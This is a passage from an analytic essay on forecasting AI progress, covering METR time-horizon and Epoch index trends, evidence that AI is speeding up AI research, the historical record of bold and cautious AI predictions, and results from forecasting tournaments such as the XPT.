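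The choice of period affected real forecasts too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 that started from the 2019–2025 trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information. That is close to the forecast's 80th percentile of 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

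Trend lines don't always favour the more bullish side of an argument. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, the leading system that month, had a horizon of about two and a half to three and a half hours, depending on the METR task set used. The trend was therefore a better guide than the arguments about training. When METR's chart first appeared, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* treated it as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI.

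### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI system, so it can compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmarks. In statistical models of this kind, the gap between ability and difficulty determines the odds of success. If ability rises by the same number of points each year, the odds of solving a given problem multiply by a constant annual factor.

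According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. But a forecaster couldn't have had Epoch's 15-point estimate in August 2025, because it used data up to December 2025. A line through only GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o1 model, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, would have given about 162.

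A straight line therefore did well after 2024, but someone who drew one before the speed-up would have been far too cautious. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the index would have risen from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to only about 154 by September 2026.

Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, that means a doubling about every four months. The same progress looks like a straight line on the index and an accelerating curve on METR's chart, so we can't tell from a chart's shape alone whether progress is steady or explosive.

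### What the scores leave out

METR has had trouble keeping its test up to date with the systems it measures. In January 2026, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the test's 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows METR's rule and leaves systems with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This excludes unreliable figures, but also the most recent evidence about whether the trend is continuing.

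In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks a program can check, but AI systems did worse on work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although they rated the newest systems "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

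A 50% horizon also means much less than many people assume, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure horizons at 95% success.

Naam argues that real work shows a much larger gap. Using the companies' own data, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while METR's trend implies horizons 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from which people are timed. In one METR comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A task that METR counts as two hours long might take an experienced insider 15 minutes.

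The more important disagreement is about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's type of curve to these figures, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 to 130 minutes, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two bands of task length, and employees may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, it suggests that bullish and cautious forecasters could both be describing OpenAI's data correctly, using different success rates.

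Nathan Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks are so unlike ordinary work. That seems too strong, because Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy and found that AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. However, every task in that comparison was scored automatically, so it doesn't show whether AI systems improve as fast on work that has no automatic score.

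Neither series predicts economic effects. A time horizon at least has a unit that people understand, while an index point has no meaning outside the index. We can't infer from a 15-point rise how many jobs a system can do or how much a firm would pay for it.

### Whether the trends will end

Nothing can double forever, and sceptics often give this as a reason to distrust all exponential trends, but computer chips show why it is hard to turn that fact into a forecast. In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law held for more than 50 years, though at a slower rate than he first predicted. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which over a decade means growth by a factor of 32 instead of about 1,000.

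Processor speed looked just as dependable for a while. Intel's chips went from 5 million cycles per second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but then engineers could hardly raise the speed without overheating them, and speeds have not doubled since. A forecaster who extended both trend lines in 2004 would have done well on components but been badly wrong on speed.

Growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems has slowed. Kwa and colleagues cite a finding that this computing power doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If the doubling had continued at the same rate for the next six years, the largest training run would now use 2.4 million times as much computation as GPT-3. Even if computation had become ten times cheaper, that run would cost more than $1 trillion, which no company has spent. Yet test scores rose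 faster after 2024, so a slowdown in one input doesn't guarantee a slowdown in capability.

Cautious forecasters name several limits that could matter soon. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and companies have already used much of the good text on the internet for training. Costs can't keep rising at recent rates either. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and another year of growth at that rate would bring the figure to almost $800,000 a day. Some of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. AI companies have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its scores. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

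Bullish forecasters reply that better methods can make up for scarce chips and power. In a public contest to train a small language model fastest on standard hardware, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Training a leading system is a much larger project, but the contest shows how much faster training can become without extra chips. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for more text, at least in subjects like coding and mathematics where a program can check the answers.

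Knowing that trends end doesn't help much without an estimate of when, and people usually base that estimate on an account of what limits the trend, which is an inside view. The outside-view alternative would be a base rate for how long technology trends last. The ranges that Kwa and colleagues give for their extrapolations use neither, because they cover only measurement error and leave out future changes in the trend. The researchers say that such changes, along with doubts about realism, account for most of their uncertainty.

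A slowdown would also have to be large or early to change some bullish forecasts much. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is only 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At 89 days per doubling, AI systems would reach it in January 2027. If the doubling time had returned to the old 207 days immediately after Opus 4.6, they would still reach it in April 2028.

### Whether AI research could bend the curve upward

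Trend lines can also be too cautious. If AI systems speed up AI research, better systems will arrive sooner and speed it up further. Past data already reflect whatever help researchers got from AI, but a straight line leaves out any increase in that help.

METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR also saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the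 next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying competitors could use it, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains that the report "is missing too much". The choice of starting period matters here too. METR itself warns, in caveats that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the later speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

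The result also depends on which systems one includes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could fit Anthropic's public systems alone, but he thinks the unreleased systems rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits well. That would mean progress accelerated, but by less than METR estimated.

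Direct tests of AI as a researcher have been less impressive. METR had six AI systems try to improve the small language model from the training contest, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% cut, so people might have cut it by about 4% with the same budget. However, the volunteers had already improved the training method about 77 times, which left few easy gains, and Anthropic's newest internal systems are more capable than those tested.

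Anthropic's staff estimate that the company's best internal system makes them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if METR is right about the speed-up, capabilities are improving only about twice as fast as before, so either the staff overestimate the benefit or other parts of research are holding progress back. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still came from people.

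In the same article, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for its index since late 2024. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress across the industry, Epoch's index would rise by about 28 points a year, and a year of new scores should be enough to distinguish that from 14.

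## The record of bold predictions about AI

Test scores show how quickly AI systems have improved, but they don't show how reliable forecasters are. To judge forecasters, many sceptics look at how earlier predictions turned out. Prominent researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and those machines did not arrive on time. Today's bold forecasts also come from people who work in the field and are excited about its newest systems, so the sceptics expect the predicted dates to be too early again.

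Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) makes a careful version of this argument. It accepts that excessive optimism in 1957 doesn't prove that optimism is unfounded now, but suggests that the people with the most expertise and imagination may get so excited about advances in their field that they understate its difficulties.

This is an outside view in the strict sense, with past AI forecasts as the reference class, much like the count Hanson proposed in 2005. Several researchers have since collected such forecasts, and their findings support only part of the sceptics' argument.

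### What the pioneers predicted

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1955) asked for ten people to spend two months on the project that became the field's founding conference. McCarthy and his co-authors thought the group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They didn't promise to solve AI in one summer, as people sometimes claim, but they were still too hopeful. McCarthy said 50 years later that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

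In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of a talk Herbert Simon gave in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

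Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, compared these forecasts with what had happened by then. IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 40 years after the talk. In 1996 a program had proved a conjecture about Robbins algebras that mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years, although a person had thought of the conjecture. Sullivan knew of nothing that clearly met the forecast about music, and found the one about psychology hard to assess. Some people had seen the problem with the chess forecast at once. One contemporary, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had laughed when he read about the program behind it because he "knew too much about chess".

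Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so Simon could have believed that machines would be able to do every job and still expected people to keep some of them. The context therefore doesn't clearly weaken his claim about capability.

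The boldest quotation of the period is also the least reliable. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". When the article appeared, Minsky denied having said this, and in the 1990s he told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Darrach described the robot rolling from room to room to find a block, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, replied that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. These problems don't prove that Minsky didn't say it, but a list of failed forecasts shouldn't depend on the quotation. Minsky made a bold prediction in his own writing in 1967, when he wrote that "within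 a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly revised his forecast of when machine intelligence would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, if anyone built one in the next hundred. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he thought it more likely than not that people would build a machine far cleverer than any human before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, compared with about 20 in his 1959 guess.

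Some later forecasts are still open. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that robots with human intelligence would be common within 50 years, or by 2038. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He added that a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for 30 years.

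The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing himself predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 computers would fool 30% of questioners in a five-minute test. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of such conversations. On that version of the test, Turing's date was about 25 years too early and Kurzweil's was slightly too late. But the rules of Kurzweil's bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require hours of questioning, which is much harder to pass.

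### How widespread the optimism was

Famous quotations come from the boldest people in a field, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. A 1972 poll is better evidence. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the next year. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

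Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer in Michie's survey at 50 years, longer than in almost every other survey up to 2015. The survey seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose 50 years may have been thinking of 35. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost nobody expected success within 20 years, while Muehlhauser puts the share at 27%. The two probably differ because people who chose "20 years" could have meant slightly less or slightly more. On either reading, most of these scientists expected it to take more than 20 years.

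The predictions were still too optimistic. When Grace wrote, only the 20-year predictions had passed their date, and nearly three quarters of the answers could still have come true. The 50-year predictions passed theirs in 2022, so about 59% of the answers have now proved too early.

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many predictions back to their original sources. He concluded that hype peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that human-level AI would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years". AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but mainly because companies could sell expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions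 of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" when they warned their colleagues against overpromising.

So the popular story of 70 years of constant promises combines a fairly short period of bold forecasts about human-level AI with a later commercial boom. Researchers also had reasons to sound cautious. Michie and nine others held a meeting in June 1972 and called it "too early" to discuss the social effects of AI. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that they said this partly because they feared for their funding.

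Some people were sceptical of the optimists even in the early 1960s. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

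Muehlhauser suspects he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI methods. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. If he is right, it complicates the sceptics' argument. Nobody in 1961 had a long record of failed AI forecasts to consult, so the people who correctly expected slow progress took an inside view by examining what the programs could and couldn't do.

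### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made the first systematic count of predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Their database contained 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala thought their data weakly supported the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough off that they may retire before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasters whose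 lifespans they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

Their most damaging claim was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) non-expert predictions. If the claim were right, knowing about AI would seem to make no difference to what people predict about it.

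AI Impacts later found that this claim was based on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether someone was an expert, but it did have one for how each person had reached their prediction. Exactly 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which roughly means that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and an amateur who relied on what experts thought counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by what each person actually did.

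| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and people outside these fields were the most cautious. In a cleaned-up version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found a median predicted date of 2033 among AGI researchers who made predictions from 2000 onwards and 2051 among other AI researchers. We can't tell from this which group knew better. AGI researchers may understand the problem best, but people are also more likely to go into AGI research if they already think it will succeed soon.

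The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The forecasters also had a lot in common. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that AI experts forecast well.

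### The censoring problem

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest. The two sets looked alike, and they took this as a hint that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. But until AGI arrives, a prediction of its arrival can only remain open or fail when its date passes. Statisticians call such data censored because some outcomes are still unknown, and here the unknown outcomes are those of the forecasters who gave the latest dates.

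Suppose nine people made forecasts in 1990. One expected AGI in 2000, the next in 2010, and so on up to 2080. Suppose also that AGI arrives in 2040, so the group is right on average.

| | What we can see in 2026 | What we will see after 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 3 | 4 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Too late | 0 | 4 |
| Still open | 6 | 0 |

By 2026, three of the nine forecasts have been settled, and all three were too early. This is no evidence of bias, because until AGI arrives, every settled forecast will be one that was too early, whether forecasters as a group were too bold, too cautious or neither. If AGI arrives in 2027, the other six forecasts will have been too late, and the group will have been too cautious overall.

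Davidson's model already takes into account that AGI hasn't arrived, which is most of what the failed forecasts show. Lowering his figure further because those forecasts failed would count much of the same evidence twice.

### What the record can still show about bias

One way to avoid the problem is to count everyone who answered at a particular time, including those whose predicted dates haven't arrived. We can do this with Michie's poll, in which at least 59% of the answers were too early. That share can only rise, so we already know the typical computer scientist in 1972 expected human-level AI too soon.

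Forecasts can also be compared with each other without knowing when AGI will arrive. The six earliest predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned data all gave a shorter wait for AGI than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been one in 64. Predictions from before and after 2000 otherwise gave similar waiting times. The founders of the field seem to have been unusually optimistic, but that is a weak reason to discount forecasts made decades later.

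AI Impacts compared the results of seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements and the rest gave roughly the same dates, with an overall difference of about a decade. People with surprising opinions are more likely to announce them, so public predictions tend to be earlier than what a survey would find. This supports moving the dates in famous forecasts modestly later, but not adjusting survey results.

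We can check predictions about specific achievements before AGI arrives. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 40, four times as long. Turing's prediction allowed 50 years and took about 75, one and a half times as long. These imply very different corrections, and both come from forecasts that eventually came true.

There are few other old forecasts to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for long-range forecasts to score and found that most were too vague or gave no probabilities. A 1964 forecast expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it isn't clear whether a chess computer should count. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities either, so we can't work out how overconfident they were. Muehlhauser also found that old forecasts rarely came with a simple method to compare them against.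 Newer tournaments and surveys that ask for probabilities avoid some of these problems.

### Cautious predictions that failed

There is a similar record of wrong predictions that computers would not do something, though some of the best-known examples are as doubtful as the Minsky quotation. People often say that Dreyfus claimed no computer would ever play good chess, and that the program Mac Hack then beat him in 1967. Dreyfus maintained that his 1965 report had described only the programs of the day. Muehlhauser warns that many later accounts misrepresent the report, and thinks its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct.

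Other cases are clearer. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. In the 1997 New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Hut's hundred years was more than five times too long, a proportionally larger error than Simon and Newell's about chess.

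Language has produced the most failures of this kind. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. Ordinary translation software has since disproved his practical conclusion that computers can't translate, whatever one thinks about intuition. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* calls true conversation with a computer an "ever-receding dream". Its author had judged a Turing test contest and could identify each computer after a couple of questions. The article described those programs fairly but was a poor guide to later ones.

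In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object moves with the table. LeCun's broader claim, that text alone is not enough for human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on this example and remains open.

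The economist Bryan Caplan made a sceptical prediction that was easier to check. In early 2023, after ChatGPT had scored a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the midterm that March. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had announced breakthroughs prematurely for decades, but that GPT-4 was a real one.

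These failures are no more representative than the bold ones. A claim that computers will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right. A cautious claim with a deadline can also fail early, but it can't succeed until the deadline arrives. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He had to wait until 1978 to win his bet, whereas Caplan looked likely to lose his within three months. Anyone who gathers cautious predictions before their deadlines will therefore find mostly failures, which is the censoring problem in reverse.

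### Bold predictions since 2016

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 the New York Times reported, in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so even a correct forecast about image analysis would not have justified his advice.

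Forecasts about self-driving cars have been both too cautious and too bullish. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard to program. Google's experimental cars were driving on Californian roads by 2010. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla's robotaxis did not carry paying passengers until June 2025, when the company started with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each one. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Musk underestimated how long it would take to make the cars reliable enough to use everywhere.

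Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a much shorter deadline when he told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. For the software industry as a whole, he was wrong. Alphabet told investors that October that AI was generating nearly half of Google's code, and Google adopts AI more readily than most companies. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

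So the figure Anthropic gave eight months after his first deadline doesn't establish that even his own company had reached 90%. But anyone who expected the share there to stay below half was further off than he was. The forecast was about lines of code, and AI tools have raised coding activity much more than software releases. Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have meant less for productivity than it seemed to.

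*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes AI progress almost month by month. In the scenario, an AI company builds a system by March 2027 that codes better than the best human programmers, and AI capabilities then rise very rapidly. The authors said this was one plausible path, and some of them expected these events to happen later.

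The *AI 2027* forecasters graded the first part of their scenario in early 2026. They found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. For instance, *AI 2027* had the best system scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of 2025, while the leading models scored about 75% that summer. The forecasters later put the pace at "more like 75%". If we stretch the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer to match, a 65% pace moves that event to about March 2028 and a 75% pace to about November 2027. This assumes the pace stays constant, whereas in the scenario AI research speeds up as the systems improve.

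People tend to grade themselves generously. Kurzweil judged that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct, while volunteers whom Armstrong recruited rated fewer than half of them true. The *AI 2027* team did judge its own scenario too bullish, as sceptics would expect, but it also chose which measures to include and how to convert scores into a pace, so an outsider might arrive at a different figure. If the team's estimates are roughly right, a reader who had halved the scenario's pace in April 2025, believing that bold forecasts of AI always come too early, would have been somewhat too cautious by the first estimate and as far off as the scenario itself by the second.

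## How scored forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasting tournaments give a fairer record than famous predictions do, because the organisers write the questions in advance, participants give probabilities, and the record includes every answer. Several tournaments and surveys since 2016 have included questions about AI, many of which now have answers. Before 2025, forecasters usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, but their errors on other questions went in both directions.

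### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the subjects involved, which included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

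Four of the results concern tests of AI. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth result is about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Test | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual outcome | Probability experts gave to it |
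|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected the least. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

How strongly these results favour the experts depends on how closely the four questions are related. The MATH result was 2.3 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and the ratios for the other questions range from 2.2 to 3.7. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the four results together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But the rapid improvement of large language models probably explains all four. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one result,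 and the ratio would be only about three.

The same people were far too bullish about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters, and this time their optimism made them less accurate. So we can't conclude from the XPT that forecasters underestimate technology in general, or that experts are usually right to be more optimistic.

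Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

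The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks, and a forecaster who predicted no change would have been wrong about all four tests in the table. The overall ranking therefore isn't evidence that the no-change rule works well for AI.

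The XPT also gives little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. One question about AGI should have an answer by 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

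### Earlier contests on Hypermind and Metaculus

A year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, held a contest for professional forecasters on the site Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, so progress they thought would take about four years took one. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best system scored 67.5%. They were too bullish about a third test, which measures how well image-recognition systems resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

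According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and experts underestimated it even more. In the XPT, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group has been reliably better on benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes more broadly that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". That is too strong, because forecasters in a larger tournament from the same period expected too much progress in some areas.

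In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts and gives more weight to people with good track records. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) tested whether the forecasts were biased.

Each forecast was a probability distribution, and Prieto calculated what percentage of it lay below the actual value. Over many questions, these percentages should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the forecaster has no bias, and should be mostly high if the forecaster expects too little progress.

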